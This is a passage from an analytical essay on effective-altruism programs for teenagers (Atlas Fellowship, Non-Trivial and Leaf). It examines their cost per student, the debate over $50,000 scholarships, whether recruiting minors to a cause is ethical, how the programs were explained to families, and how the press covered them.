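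Families paid for about 221 of the 368 students enrolled in the winter, at an average of roughly $204 each. The direct cost was about $95 per enrolled student, so the average payment covered two students. This is a good way to fund free places, as long as enough parents are willing to pay for what others get free.

Tuition would not fund all of Leaf, though. The surplus from both cohorts was $29,000, less than one full-time salary, before subtracting Leaf's general running costs. If Leaf taught twice as many students on the same terms, it would still need a foundation to pay its permanent staff. Non-Trivial charges no fees, so tuition covers none of its costs.

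### The cost per student

In February 2023 the critic who had added up Atlas's awards estimated in *Atlas Fellowship* that each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000. The critic started from the $50,000 scholarship and argued that the cost of instructors, the venue and everything else should be divided among the fellows too. Atlas had not yet filed any accounts, so the estimate was an outsider's guess.

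The table compares the guess with estimates based on what the programs later reported. The Atlas figures count students who attended, and the online figures count students who finished.

| Program | Spending | Students | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 2022, critic's estimate | Not itemized | About 100 | $80,000–$90,000 |
| Atlas 2022, first return | $3.53 million | 106 | $33,300 |
| Atlas 2022, larger version | $8.11 million | 106 | $76,500 |
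| Atlas 2023 | $4.46 million | 88 | $50,600 |
| Non-Trivial 2026, both programs | About $300,000 | 417 | About $720 |
| Leaf, winter 2026 | About $35,000 | 320 | About $110 |
| Leaf, summer 2026 | About $40,000 | 364 | About $110 |

The critic was nearly right. The larger version of the 2022 accounts shows $76,500 per student, with about $57,600 for awards and $18,900 for everything else. That total somewhat overstates the cost of one fellow's place, because it includes awards to finalists and to fellows who did not attend. If Atlas chose 128 fellows, as Lumiere Education reports, the average falls to about $63,000. But CEA may have paid some early bills that never appeared in Atlas's accounts, which would make the actual cost higher.

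Scholarships also differ from rent because a student who received $50,000 from Atlas could still spend it on college, while the money Atlas spent on a room in Berkeley was gone by the end of the summer. Both use up the budget of a donor choosing between grants, but the $18,900 figure is the better measure of how expensive the teaching was.

By that measure Atlas became more expensive in its second year. It cut the scholarship by $40,000, but the average cost per student fell by only about $26,000, because spending on everything except awards rose to about $39,000 per student, or about $35,000 after subtracting the rent Atlas collected from other groups. Occupancy alone cost more than all of that year's awards, and lawyers and accountants cost $233,000, more than travel. The comparison exaggerates the increase if CEA paid part of the 2022 staff costs, since Atlas reported only about $171,000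 for salaries and benefits that year.

Atlas kept spending after it stopped teaching. In 2024 it spent $827,375, of which Impala attributes about $604,000 to offices, occupancy and IT. Together with the two earlier years, this brings Atlas's total spending to $13.4 million, or about $69,000 for each of its 194 students. The total includes awards that Atlas had promised but not yet paid. At the end of 2024 it owed about $1.6 million, nearly all of it in awards, and had about $2.2 million in cash, so it should be able to pay its fellows.

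Non-Trivial's $720 is an average over two very different programs. The calculation includes the summer fellows among the 417, on the assumption that they had all taken Research Foundations earlier in the year. A fellow costs much more than a student who takes only the first course. On these figures, the upper limit is $2,400 per fellow, which would be the cost if the whole $300,000 had gone to the 125 fellows who finished.

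The Infrastructure Fund's 2024 grant of $394,000 was for 100 extra students, or $3,940 each. Subtracting the $2,000 scholarship leaves $1,940 per student for teaching and support. This is below the $2,400 limit and suggests that a fellowship place costs around $2,000 before any award.

The $300,000 may not include the $63,000 that Non-Trivial gave out in project grants and scholarships in 2026. If it doesn't, the average rises to about $870. The $300,000 also leaves out $7,000 in prizes from partner organisations and any time that mentors, judges and speakers gave for free. It may not cover the cost of leading the organisation or of developing the courses in earlier years, which can be large. Open Philanthropy's first three grants to Non-Trivial came to about $2.6 million, and at least 713 students finished one of its programs in 2023 and 2024. If Non-Trivial had spent all of that money by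 the end of 2024, it spent about $3,600 on each of those students, five times the 2026 average.

Leaf's $110 is the least complete figure in the table, since it covers only what Leaf spent on running each cohort and excludes the salaries of permanent staff. The $110 is roughly double the £40 per student that Harris reported in 2024, though Harris may have counted different things. Including the 1,127 independent learners who finished a Leaf course in 2026 would lower the average to about $40.

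An Atlas student got many more hours of teaching than a Leaf student, who spends about 25 hours on a course, but each hour cost far more. If Atlas filled ten hours a day with classes and conversation for 11 days, its 2022 program in Berkeley cost about $170 per student per hour, excluding the awards. That is about forty times the cost of Leaf's online courses, which is a little over $4 per student per hour.

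## The dispute over giving teenagers $50,000

In February 2023 a former SPARC student saw Open Philanthropy's second grant to Atlas in a newsletter and asked on the EA Forum why a hundred high school students needed $50,000 each. The thread drew 89 comments, several of them from fellows, and is listed on the forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page.

Forum users had argued about the scholarship ten months earlier. In *The Vultures Are Circling* (2022), a user called CitizenTen warned that easy money was attracting young people who only pretended to care about effective altruism, and gave Atlas's award as an example.

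The fullest defenses of the amount came from commenters. Put together, their case goes like this:

1. A few people do most of the good that a program like Atlas can hope for.
2. A large award persuades more of those people to apply.
3. Money they can spend freely lets them do research, start a project or take a gap year.
4. Help at 17 can change a whole career.

All of this is an argument for the scholarship. Atlas could have run its summer program without one, as SPARC did.

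### Do a few people do most of the good?

One commenter argued that if people differ enormously in how much good they might do, a single student from the 99th percentile could be worth more than ten from the 95th. In that case, paying an extra $45,000 or so to get that student would make sense.

Whether this is right depends on how much people differ in impact. Suppose impact follows the 80/20 rule, where a fifth of people do four-fifths of the good, and the same pattern continues all the way up. Someone at the 99th percentile then does about four times as much good as someone at the 95th, so the ten students would be the better choice. But the average for the top 1% is about 16 times the average for the next 4%, because a handful of people at the very top raise it. The argument therefore holds only if Atlas has a real chance of selecting those few people.

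Some grantmakers think they can spot the best projects in advance. The first lesson in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* is that the top grants are much better than the marginal ones, even before anyone knows the results. Another is that grantmakers often reject applications because the person and the project are a poor fit. A grantmaker can judge that fit when an adult proposes a project, but Atlas was choosing sixteen-year-olds who mostly had no project yet, so its staff had much less evidence to judge by.

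Defenders also pointed to the Thiel Fellowship, which gives young people $100,000 to pursue their own projects and has some famous alumni. They argued that a similar group more interested in doing good than in making money might achieve a great deal. A skeptic replied that Atlas was unlikely to attract students of the same quality in its first year, because it was new and sounded odd to most people, while the Thiel Fellowship had already received years of publicity. Someone who knew several Atlas fellows disagreed and called them extremely capable, but admitted that they were not a fair sample.

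Another commenter thought the Thiel Fellowship was more like Open Philanthropy's own Century Fellowship, which is for people of about college age who are ready to start something. That seems right. It is easier to decide to fund a 20-year-old with a working prototype than a 16-year-old with a high test score. We also can't tell from the success of a few Thiel fellows how they would have done without the money.

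### Would a smaller award attract the same people?

The critic guessed that $25,000 would attract 80% to 90% of the same applicants, and suspected that even $5,000 would do just as well if students could spend it on anything. The evidence was thin and came from two other programs. Non-Trivial offered only about $500, and Emergent Ventures, a grant program for ambitious people, attracted exceptional applicants with what the critic took to be a few thousand dollars. A commenter replied that most Emergent Ventures grants were closer to $10,000, and that nobody knew what sort of student Non-Trivial's money had attracted. But the commenter agreed that the scholarship should be smaller, and wanted it to be between $10,000 and $30,000.

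Non-Trivial's record since then supports the critic. In its first year it drew more than three times as many applications as Atlas had, for an award one-hundredth the size. The comparison is rough, because taking part in an online fellowship is easier than flying to California, and the two programs advertised differently. Still, it is evidence against the idea that able teenagers need the offer of $50,000 before they will apply.

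Halving 100 scholarships of $50,000 would save $2.5 million. If a fifth of the students Atlas wanted then stayed away, as the critic guessed, and nobody of any value replaced them, the program would lose a fifth of its value. The cut would therefore make sense only if the whole program was worth less than $12.5 million. One defender imagined that the founders and funders might expect more than $500 million worth of impact. On that view the cut would be foolish, because it would lose more than $100 million worth of impact to save $2.5 million.

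Even if one fellow in the hundred will do nearly all the good, losing a random fifth of the fellows still loses a fifth of the value on average, because there is a one in five chance of losing that fellow. Replacements would make up less of the loss, though, since the next student on the list is unlikely to have as much impact. It matters more whether the highest-impact students care more about the money than the others do. They might, because they have the best alternatives, or they might come for the conversation alone, as SPARC's olympiad medallists had been doing for a decade.

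A related dispute concerned fellows whose parents could already pay for college. Judging by the poll of fellows, this group was smaller than the critic thought. One defender argued that wealth was, if anything, a reason to pay more, because a small sum won't tempt someone who doesn't need it. The defender's example was high-frequency traders, whom firms pay even though they don't need their salaries. Others said that having rich parents is different from having money, because parents who would gladly pay for Stanford may refuse to pay for a year of unpaid research.

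The comparison with traders is flawed, though, because a trading firm pays traders to come in and trade every day, while Atlas fellows could take the scholarship without attending the summer program. A rich student who applied only for the money didn't have to give Atlas anything in return.

Another commenter thought a big award could do harm even if it put nobody off, because people who join a project that pays badly show that they care about it, and a big award removes that test. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains people to start charities, had found good founders while offering them little money. The test is harsh on teenagers from poor families, who may care just as much but need to earn money over the summer. Perhaps with this in mind, a finalist proposed varying the award by country, with about $20,000 for students from most of the world and $10,000 for those in places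 like the United States, Canada and Britain.

### What students could do with the money

A researcher with no connection to Atlas defended the $50,000 awards from personal experience. As a student, the researcher had done some early research while selling dull corporate software and teaching mathematics to pay the bills. The researcher wished to have that time back, and would have spent it on research if given $50,000.

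A skeptic answered that people in effective altruism could already get money for this from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects and covers living expenses for people starting out in research. But the fund's grants were slow to arrive, according to one reply, and a student who already has money can begin at once. The researcher had won a grant from the fund, but only after settling on a clear direction. Applying earlier would have been "very awkward", because there was no project to describe yet.

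The best case for unrestricted money is that a teenager who doesn't yet know what to work on can't write a convincing proposal, and may need time to look around. One fellow said the attraction of the Atlas scholarship was that, unlike most large scholarships, it didn't have to be spent on tuition. A student could hire an expert tutor, travel to a conference or pay for a small experiment.

CitizenTen called the scholarship "no strings attached". A co-founder objected that Atlas had restricted the money to education, as did a commenter on *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022), a post about the movement's sudden wealth. The phrase was unfair to Atlas's terms, but Atlas could do little to enforce them. Students could take all the money at 18, and one reader pointed out that an instruction to spend it on education would not worry anyone who had cheated to get it. In 2023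 Atlas kept the condition for the smaller scholarship.

The rules were also a problem for the defenders. One commenter asked why Atlas required academic expenses at all if the aim was freedom, and the researcher who had sold software conceded the point. A strict rule would have ruled out some of the exploring that made the money valuable, but without one Atlas had to trust a hundred teenagers it had met a few months earlier.

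Most fellows seem to have left the money unspent, and one saw no reason to look for ways to use it because it did not expire. This is evidence against the view that the teenagers went on a spending spree. It is also weak evidence against the claim that they lacked money for research, though they had held the money for less than a year and many were still at school.

A student with $50,000 in reserve can benefit without spending it. Fellows mentioned being able to turn down a corporate job, or take a few months over a project without worrying about rent. But if the scholarship was mainly insurance, Atlas could have provided it more cheaply by promising to consider requests up to $50,000 and keeping whatever nobody needed. The Atlas Fund already did something similar for projects.

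### Does early help change a career?

One commenter called the scholarship "talent arbitrage", arguing that an 18-year-old earns very little but may have a six-figure salary five years later, so $50,000 is a small price for influencing their next forty years. The same commenter listed the theory's weak points: it is hard to influence anyone's career, the values a program teaches may be mistaken, and able Americans soon have offers from employers with more money and status.

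Another problem with the arbitrage comparison is that Atlas, unlike the buyer in ordinary arbitrage, owned nothing after paying. A fellow could take the award at 18 and join a bank at 22 without breaking a promise. Atlas was relying on persuasion and gratitude, and most of the persuasion may have come from the classes.

A fellow who had worked at two of the later summer sessions was more hopeful. This person estimated that about 60 of the fellows were likely to study computer science, mathematics or something close to them. Fewer than 500 people worldwide then worked full time on AI alignment, so even a few recruits would make a noticeable difference. Most fellows also engaged with the curriculum, although they had won the money before they arrived and were free to ignore it. Those the fellow had kept up with were still interested in AI risk months later, though the fellow admitted that these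 were probably the keenest ones.

All this is evidence that the summer program interested people. But it is little evidence that the $50,000 mattered, because the same students might have been just as interested after a free trip and a $10,000 scholarship.

The fellow did make one argument that depends on the size of the prize. Atlas's application required applicants to analyze an essay on AI risk and write a counterargument. With $50,000 at stake, thousands of bright teenagers had a reason to read the essay carefully, including the great majority who would not win. One applicant told Atlas that the questions had "forced me to genuinely think". This seems to be a real benefit, and an unusual one for a scholarship application. Still, only applicants who reached the later stages had to write at length, and a prize of $10,000 would surely get most teenagers to read an essay.

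### Students who pretend to care

CitizenTen's worry was an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If grantmakers look for young people who talk about reducing suffering or preventing extinction, and pay them well, more young people will learn to talk that way. *The Vultures Are Circling* described people boasting online that they had won grants by pretending to care, and chat servers where applicants discussed how to game the process. One reader of the thread recalled that $50,000 was more than their household earned in a year, and thought plenty of their classmates would have worked very hard to get it.

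The evidence was weak, and CitizenTen admitted as much when a commenter asked how common this was. It was hearsay and conversations with people whom CitizenTen did not want to expose. The post itself described the problem as one that had not really arrived yet. CitizenTen also opposed the obvious remedies, such as tests of loyalty to the movement or giving less money to the young, and pointed out that Alexander Hamilton was running a business at 16. (One Hamilton doesn't tell us much about how the average sixteen-year-old would handle a grant.)

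Even so, the logic of the warning is sound. If a program has 1,000 sincere applicants and 100 pretenders, and its staff accept 10% of the sincere applicants and 2% of the pretenders, it will admit 100 sincere students and two pretenders. If word of the money spreads and 2,000 pretenders apply, equally skilled staff will admit 40 of them, and pretenders will make up 29% of the class. These numbers are invented, but they show how a selection process can produce worse results without anybody becoming careless.

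Teenagers are also harder to screen than adults. Someone who has spent five years on badly paid charity work is probably sincere, but few sixteen-year-olds have had the chance to show that kind of commitment. *Grant applications and grand narratives* adds that applications which reward an inspiring story favor people who feel no duty to be truthful. Such applications also put underconfident people at a disadvantage, and some of them never apply. A $50,000 prize could make both problems worse.

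However, Atlas was less exposed to this than CitizenTen assumed. It chose students largely for their reasoning rather than their values, and applicants can't fake solving a puzzle in a live interview. Giving $50,000 to a clever student who wanted only the money would have been a poor use of it, but that student could have got in without lying much and might then have found the ideas interesting.

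A less obvious danger is that honest students start to adjust their opinions. One commenter worried that impressionable teenagers who thought certain beliefs earned rewards would stop raising doubts about them. They might do so without noticing. Atlas's request for a counterargument was a sensible safeguard, but an anxious applicant could still wonder how strong a counterargument the staff wanted.

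Adults in effective altruism were having the same argument about their own pay. One person replying to *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* said that the right salary depends on what the movement is for. High salaries make little sense, they argued, if it is a support network for people already troubled by the world's problems, because committed members will give the surplus away and others will join for the wrong reasons. But if it is a project to recruit everyone else, it should pay as well as a hedge fund. Another person wanted salaries to reflect impact, whatever the worker's motives.

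Atlas was trying to reach outsiders, which makes generous awards easier to defend. But it promised students $50,000 based on an application, before they had done any work, whereas an employer pays a salary for work and can stop paying someone who turns out not to care about it.

The subject has come up again as employees of AI companies prepare to give away large fortunes. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) quoted CitizenTen's passage about Atlas and argued that the collapse of FTX had cut the discussion short. One commenter worried much less about a student faking an interest to get a free trip than about charities softening their views to please donors from the AI industry. Another post on the forum, *Maybe this will sound impolite, but are we now in the vulture-feeding business*, asked whether it was wise to advertise that $37 billion to $100 billion might be coming.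 Its author could tolerate recruits who saw charity as just another job, but feared outright scammers.

### The table and other rumors

The February 2023 critic also repeated rumors about Atlas's spending, the best known being that it had bought a coffee table for $10,000. A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, recognized the table, which uses a magnet and a metal ball to draw patterns in sand, and gave its list price as about $2,200. Lightcone had bought it from Atlas at that price a few months earlier because Atlas's management thought the purchase excessive, so the table ultimately cost Atlas nothing.

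People kept arguing about the table anyway. The buyer thought it helped conversation and was worth the money. A reader doubted that it helped more than a $300 table would, and suspected that people who value their time very highly can talk themselves into almost any purchase. That suspicion is reasonable, given that the movement prides itself on counting costs. But the two tables differed in price by only $1,900, while 100 scholarships of $50,000 cost $4 million more than 100 of $10,000, a difference about 2,100 times as large. People looking for waste at Atlas would have done better to ask about the building than the table.

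The other rumors were never settled. The critic had heard that Atlas kept no record of what it bought, so a laptop could disappear unnoticed. Someone who had seen the storerooms found them sensibly stocked, but that doesn't show whether Atlas kept records. A contractor had supposedly heard one of the founders dismiss the idea of budgets. The Lightcone employee couldn't confirm this but defended the attitude. The employee had told some of Lightcone's own builders to put speed and quality first and to ask only about unplanned purchases above $15,000. Checking every small decision had taken up staff time worth more than the savings. Atlas did not plan to answer the critic's post, because its leadership thought the post had done too much harm to individuals.

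The critic also raised a possible conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's first grant to Atlas. Open Philanthropy replied that the grant's investigator had followed its disclosure policy.

### Eight lives per fellow

The critic compared the spending with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The critic wrote that donating $50,000 there would save more than ten lives. The critic estimated the full cost per fellow at $80,000 to $90,000, enough to save more than 20.

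The relevant sum in the dispute about award size is the difference between a large scholarship and a modest one. Cutting 100 awards from $50,000 to $10,000 would free $4 million. At $5,000 per life saved, spending that money on bed nets would save 800 lives, or eight per fellow. To match the nets, the extra $40,000 per fellow would have to do as much good as saving eight lives, on top of whatever the summer program and a $10,000 scholarship would have done.

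The extra money won't make a difference for every fellow, so those it does affect must achieve enough to justify the money given to the rest as well. The table shows how much each of them would need to achieve, first in lives saved and then as an equivalent donation to the same charity in today's money.

| Fellows whose path the extra money changes | Extra lives each must save | Equivalent donation from each |
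|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | $40,000 |
| 20 | 40 | $200,000 |
| 5 | 160 | $800,000 |
| 1 | 800 | $4,000,000 |

None of these is absurd. Twenty fellows who each gave $10,000 a year for 20 years would cover the cost, and many graduates of top universities could afford that. The harder condition to meet is that they would have to give because they had received $50,000 at 17, and would not have given after receiving $10,000.

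The extra $4 million may look much easier to justify to someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction. Suppose the 500 alignment researchers of the time were together reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, they would save 80 million lives on average, or 160,000 per researcher. The money would then save as many lives as the nets if it had just a 0.5% chance of producing one more researcher as useful as the average. But if the 500 were reducing the risk by only one in 100,000, each would save 160 lives on average, and the money would have to produce five more researchers. Nobody knows which estimate of the risk reduction is closer to the truth, or whether either is close. People who also count future generations would multiply the lives saved in both cases by a large number. The two sides in the thread probably found it so hard to persuade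 each other because they could agree about the students and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much good a career in AI safety does.

The fellow who had worked at the summer sessions predicted that the first year's students would together save more than 2,000 lives. The fellow assumed that Atlas had cost $10 million, which would save 2,000 lives if spent on bed nets at $5,000 a life. The fellow was therefore predicting that Atlas would save more lives than nets would for the same money, but was open about having only anecdotes as support. The prediction also concerns the whole program, which could have been worth its cost even if the last $40,000 of each scholarship was not.

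Some defenders said that a project this new needed a few years before anyone could judge it, and that investors don't go through a start-up's furniture receipts. Waiting is fair advice about the program as a whole, but it wouldn't have shown what difference the $50,000 made, because every 2022 fellow outside the Indian version was offered the same amount. To learn what the extra money did, Atlas would have had to offer similar students different amounts and follow both groups.

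Open Philanthropy had set this money aside for global catastrophic risks, and would probably have spent it on another project of that kind rather than on malaria nets. $4 million would have paid for about 1,000 places at Non-Trivial, at the $3,940 per student that the Infrastructure Fund allowed for extra students in 2024. Alternatively, it could have paid for 400 more Atlas scholarships at $10,000 each, or about 80 complete places at what Atlas spent per student in 2023. If a few students do most of the good and nobody can identify them at 16, there is a good case for choosing more students.

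## Whether teenagers should be recruited to a cause, and how the public saw it

A cheaper program with more places would satisfy people who thought Atlas spent too much, but those who think a movement shouldn't recruit sixteen-year-olds would like it even less than Atlas, because it would reach more teenagers.

### The case against

People between 14 and 18 are still working out what they believe, and few know enough about AI or pandemics to notice what a confident adult has left out. A free trip or a prize gives them a reason to agree with whoever offers it. If a program looks like general education but exists to find workers for a movement, students and parents can't take that into account when deciding whether to apply.

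Effective altruists also have an unusually strong reason to persuade. In a field short of people, someone who recruits two others may do more good than someone who simply joins. Hazem Hassan, who runs the effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, made this argument for the club in *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 article in the Penn student magazine 34th Street. In the same article, Crystal Lin described leaving a similar post at the University of Toronto. Lin found it hard to introduce the ideas without implying that students should choose their careers accordingly, and "didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt". Both were talking about university students, who are mostly adults. A high school student who hasn't yet chosen a degree has more to lose from bad advice.

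The beliefs can be a burden. Hassan, who discovered effective altruism in high school, compared expecting an AI catastrophe to thinking the whole world has cancer, and said many people in the movement had mental health problems. This is a reason to teach the subject carefully, but not necessarily to avoid it, since schools also teach teenagers about nuclear war and climate change.

The usual opening pitch, that newcomers are about to learn something hugely important that few people know, can sound suspicious. When McIntyre launched Non-Trivial's first course, a reader of *Announcing Non-trivial* pointed out that cults and scams use the same pitch. The reader thought effective altruists had good grounds for their claim, but advised them to explain why they were so confident when most of the public was not.

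### What defenders can answer

Teenagers would still hear plenty of opinions about what to do with their lives if effective altruists stayed away. Schools and churches try to shape what teenagers value, and companies sponsor competitions partly to find future employees. In Leaf's 2024 review of its pilots, Harris argued that clever students otherwise drift into careers that their families like or that carry status, or take up whichever problems are in the news.

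The students also choose to apply, and anyone on an online course can easily leave. All three programs teach students to question arguments, which should make them harder to mislead, including by their own teachers.

These are good points, but the first two depend on families knowing what the program is for. Parents who send a child to a church youth group know that the church hopes the child will believe. The Perse School's article about its four Atlas fellows, *Atlas Fellowship*, quotes one who chose freely to apply, but did so because of an interest in American universities and was attracted by the trip to California and the scholarship.

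Lessons in spotting bad arguments also protect students, although the staff decide which arguments the students see. One way to tell teaching from recruitment is to ask how the staff would feel about a student who listened carefully, disagreed and became a nurse, since a recruiter would count that as a failure and a teacher should be content with it.

### What families could find out

Atlas was fairly open about its subjects but gave less prominence to effective altruism's influence on its staff. Its main web page named existential risks, advanced AI and Atlas's funder, Open Philanthropy. A parent who read only that page would not have learned that effective altruism had inspired the staff. Atlas explained this in its list of frequently asked questions, in an item that its 2023 announcement described as "second from the bottom".

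Vollmer wrote in that announcement that Atlas chose instructors it trusted to help students clarify their own values "rather than trying to change them". Vollmer also wrote that the program was not meant to change career plans, but Open Philanthropy had made its first grant to help students pursue "highly impactful" careers. It counted the grant as part of its work to increase the number of people reducing global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy gave much the same purpose for its second grant, four months before the announcement.

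The two descriptions are compatible if Open Philanthropy expected that able students who learned to reason well would choose this work without being pushed. But a teacher who shares that expectation may find it hard to tell whether an unconvinced student has thought too little or has thought enough and disagrees.

Non-Trivial was open with effective altruists from the start. McIntyre told them that, like 80,000 Hours, it aimed to get more people working on the world's most important problems. The EA Forum's entry on Non-Trivial described it as a platform for introducing talented teenagers to the core ideas of effective altruism. The high school student who preferred its lessons to the movement's usual courses also praised it for "subtly teaching EA principles", though a worried parent would object to that subtlety.

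The funder's later descriptions of Non-Trivial mix education and recruitment. Open Philanthropy wrote in October 2023 that it was supporting a fellowship for young people who wanted to help solve pressing problems, and that the grant would help build the community focused on catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) refers to young people "exploring high-impact research careers" and classifies the grant as "capacity building", which here means increasing the supply of people and organisations in the field.

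Leaf shows the sharpest contrast between how a program is described to teenagers and how it is described to effective altruists. In spring 2026 an English school posted a flyer in which Leaf offered to prepare talented teenagers "to have a positive impact at university and with their careers". The flyer has no mention of effective altruism or existential risk, although one of the four courses is about the dangers of AI and a former student mentions AI safety. *Leaf Summer 2026*, a listing of the same courses on effective altruism's main website, gives "Building effective altruism" as the cause area and lists increased engagement with the movement first among the ways the courses might do good. Non-Trivial's listing there, *Online incubator with mentorship*, has the same labels along with several others.

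The labels are weak evidence, because they look like choices from a fixed menu and someone at the website may have picked them. Harris's review is better evidence, because it counts encouraging "some engagement with effective altruism and longtermism" as a success of the 2022 residential. Harris also noted that students on the first history course reported larger increases in interest in effective altruism and support for improving the long-term future than students on the 2023 residential. Most of Leaf's money up to then had come from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. A parent whose child signed up for a course called History to Shape History would probably not have guessed that Leaf was measuring these attitudes.

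All of this was public, since Harris published the review under his own name and Open Philanthropy put its grants online. But parents had to know where to look to find it, and the people who most needed the information were the least likely to read the EA Forum. Leaf could fix much of the problem by adding a line to its flyer saying that it grew out of effective altruism. This might put some families off, but they are the ones to whom the information would matter.

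### Whether students heard the other side

Atlas's application asked for a counterargument on AI risk and was probably the program's most balanced piece of teaching. One of the Perse students said the staff cared more about the thought process than about getting the "right" answer.

The summer program may have been less balanced. Evan Osgood, a 2022 fellow, told 34th Street Magazine about a class in which AI alignment researchers came to talk about their work. Osgood was convinced by the end, and seems to have been struck that only about 100 people worked on the problem, compared with thousands trying to make AI more capable. The small size of the field is an excellent reason to join if the danger is real, but it can't show that the danger is real, because a field may be small either because people have overlooked the problem or because most experts doubt it is serious. Students needed to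 hear from someone who doubted it, and Osgood did not mention such a speaker. But one interview is weak evidence about the whole program, and other instructors may have argued the other side.

Criticism of Non-Trivial began with the format of its first course, whose quizzes included yes-or-no questions such as whether PlayPumps, roundabouts that pump water while children play on them, are effective. The format reminded one reader of a compulsory "Value Education" class at school, which the reader had agreed with but skipped to read something more challenging. The reader who had disputed the question about who saves more lives objected that marking such answers wrong used authority to make students accept a view. The PlayPumps question seems fairer, because evidence can settle whether a pump delivers water.

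Samuel Ratnam, who attended both Atlas and Non-Trivial, gave the harshest description of the later worksheets, saying they feel like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". Yet Ratnam does alignment research, lives with others who work on AI safety, and used the cheerful phrase "AI safety-pilled" for the program's effect. The magazine does not give the year, so the worksheets may have been the ones Non-Trivial rewrote in 2024, when it also added criticism of effective altruism to the curriculum.

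Ratnam later returned to Non-Trivial as a facilitator and remembers trying to persuade others in turn. Former students are convenient discussion leaders, at Leaf as well as Non-Trivial, but those who return are likely to be the ones the course convinced. This problem is harder to fix than a worksheet, because a program that relied on them could add a critical reading every week and still have nobody in the room who agreed with it. Hiring a few facilitators who had finished the course unconvinced would help.

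A third former fellow, whom the magazine calls Alice, objected to the way Atlas practised open debate. On the last night, an instructor who had learned that Alice was a feminist took her away from the celebrations to argue about sexism. The instructor set a timer and told her she could rejoin the others when it rang. By then she was crying, but she stayed to argue because she felt that showing emotion would count against her among people who prized rationality. Two other men had also challenged her beliefs during the program. The article includes no reply from Atlas or the instructor, so this is only Alice's account.

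Alice's account complicates the defense that these programs teach students to question everything. An instructor and a student are not equals in a debate, especially when the subject is whether people like the student are less suited to reasoning. If every belief is open to challenge, a student who would rather not discuss something cannot politely decline. But her account also shows that a fellow could hear the case for AI risk and reject it. She thought the idea appealed to rich white men because they had little else to fear, kept her distance from the movement afterwards, and now leads advocacy for minority students.

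Some fellows experienced the same atmosphere very differently. Vollmer reported that for some, Atlas was the first time adults had taken their arguments seriously. Being taken seriously is good for teenagers, and it probably also makes them more willing to believe those adults.

### Prizes, jobs and belief

The timing of an award may influence what students say they believe more than its size does. Atlas chose its scholarship winners before they flew to Berkeley, so a fellow could dismiss AI risk there without losing any of the $50,000. Non-Trivial awards smaller scholarships at the end of its program, based on judges' scores for students' projects, so its students have more reason to wonder what the judges want to hear. In 2024 Non-Trivial changed its prize rules to try to stop judges from favoring particular problems, which was the right thing to address.

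Other rewards are less visible. Atlas hired at least one fellow to teach at later sessions, and could give others grants for their projects. By autumn 2026, Non-Trivial and Leaf had referred former students to outside organisations more than 1,500 times that year, and had invited organisations on the EA Forum to get in touch when recruiting. Most students would welcome such an introduction, but one who wants to reform prisons can probably expect fewer than one who wants to work on biosecurity, and students can notice this without being told.

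Staff could check how much the rewards matter by asking students about their views anonymously, several months after the last prize and referral, and comparing the answers with what the same group wrote during the course. If enthusiasm for AI safety had fallen sharply, some of it had presumably been for show.

### Reports of harm

In the 2024 review of Leaf's pilots, Harris acknowledged that some of the known risks of outreach to high school students had "been borne out to some extent" at the early residentials, and gave feeling overwhelmed as an example. That November, *Leaf's past successes and uncertain future* summed up the record as "No major disasters!" and added that the staff took students' wellbeing seriously.

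In 2026, Non-Trivial said it had received no reports of harm from content, ideology or relations between people on that year's Research Foundations course, in feedback forms or through an anonymous form. If all 417 students who finished had answered, and if anyone harmed would have reported it, having no reports would suggest that fewer than about one student in 140 came to harm. Neither condition is likely to hold completely. Another 115 students were accepted but did not finish, and they had less reason to fill in a form.

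The statement is reassuring about distress, because a badly upset student could have complained anonymously. It is less informative about undue persuasion, which people seldom report as a harm. Ratnam felt that the worksheets indoctrinated students but still came back to help run the program. A better question for the form would be whether students had heard the best arguments against what they were taught and could explain one.

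### What the press reported

The earliest coverage was friendly and local. The Perse School's 2022 article named both of Atlas's funders and described a course on how to tackle the world's most pressing problems. It did not mention effective altruism or existential risk, so parents at the school would have learned more from Atlas's own website.

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a long article on how elite universities had become interested in the danger of AI. It covers only universities and does not name Atlas, Non-Trivial or Leaf. It describes AI safety clubs on about 20 campuses and an Open Philanthropy fellowship that could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year. According to the article, Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline" of talent. Open Philanthropy replied that this was roughly its total AI spending over eight years, that less than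 5% of it (under $25 million) had gone to student activities such as groups and courses, and that most student organizers received far less than $80,000.

Much of the article also applies to the programs for teenagers. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's AI alignment group, drew the recruitment plan as a tree, with a large number of students as the soil and the most promising rising through the trunk. In an email to students about a seminar, Mukobi warned of human extinction and offered free bubble tea, but did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. Leaf's flyer does not mention effective altruism either, and is vaguer about the risks.

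Critics in the article, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, said the movement was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that those harms also deserved a strong response and came from the same underlying problem, that AI systems do not behave as their makers intend. A student who heard both arguments would be well placed to judge them. Stanford students could hear both because skeptics taught there, including Paul Edwards, who helped run a class on human extinction but thought an AI takeover was a long way off and worried that the movement's online forums bypassed academic experts. A sixteen-year-old at a residential program has few skeptics to ask and depends much more on the organizers to invite them.

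34th Street Magazine's April 2026 article names Atlas and Non-Trivial, but not Leaf, and presents them as the first stage of a path that continues through university clubs to jobs in AI safety. (It also gives Atlas just over 4,000 applicants in 2022 instead of Lumiere Education's 7,000, which would raise the acceptance rate to around 3%.) The article is critical, but it includes believers' explanations of why they think the danger justifies the recruiting. Its evidence about the teenage programs comes mainly from Osgood, Ratnam and Alice, three of the roughly 200 students who attended Atlas. Two of them now work on AI safety. A reporter writing about a path into AI safety would look for people who had followed it, so the article can't show how many other students did.

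## What students went on to do, and why Atlas closed

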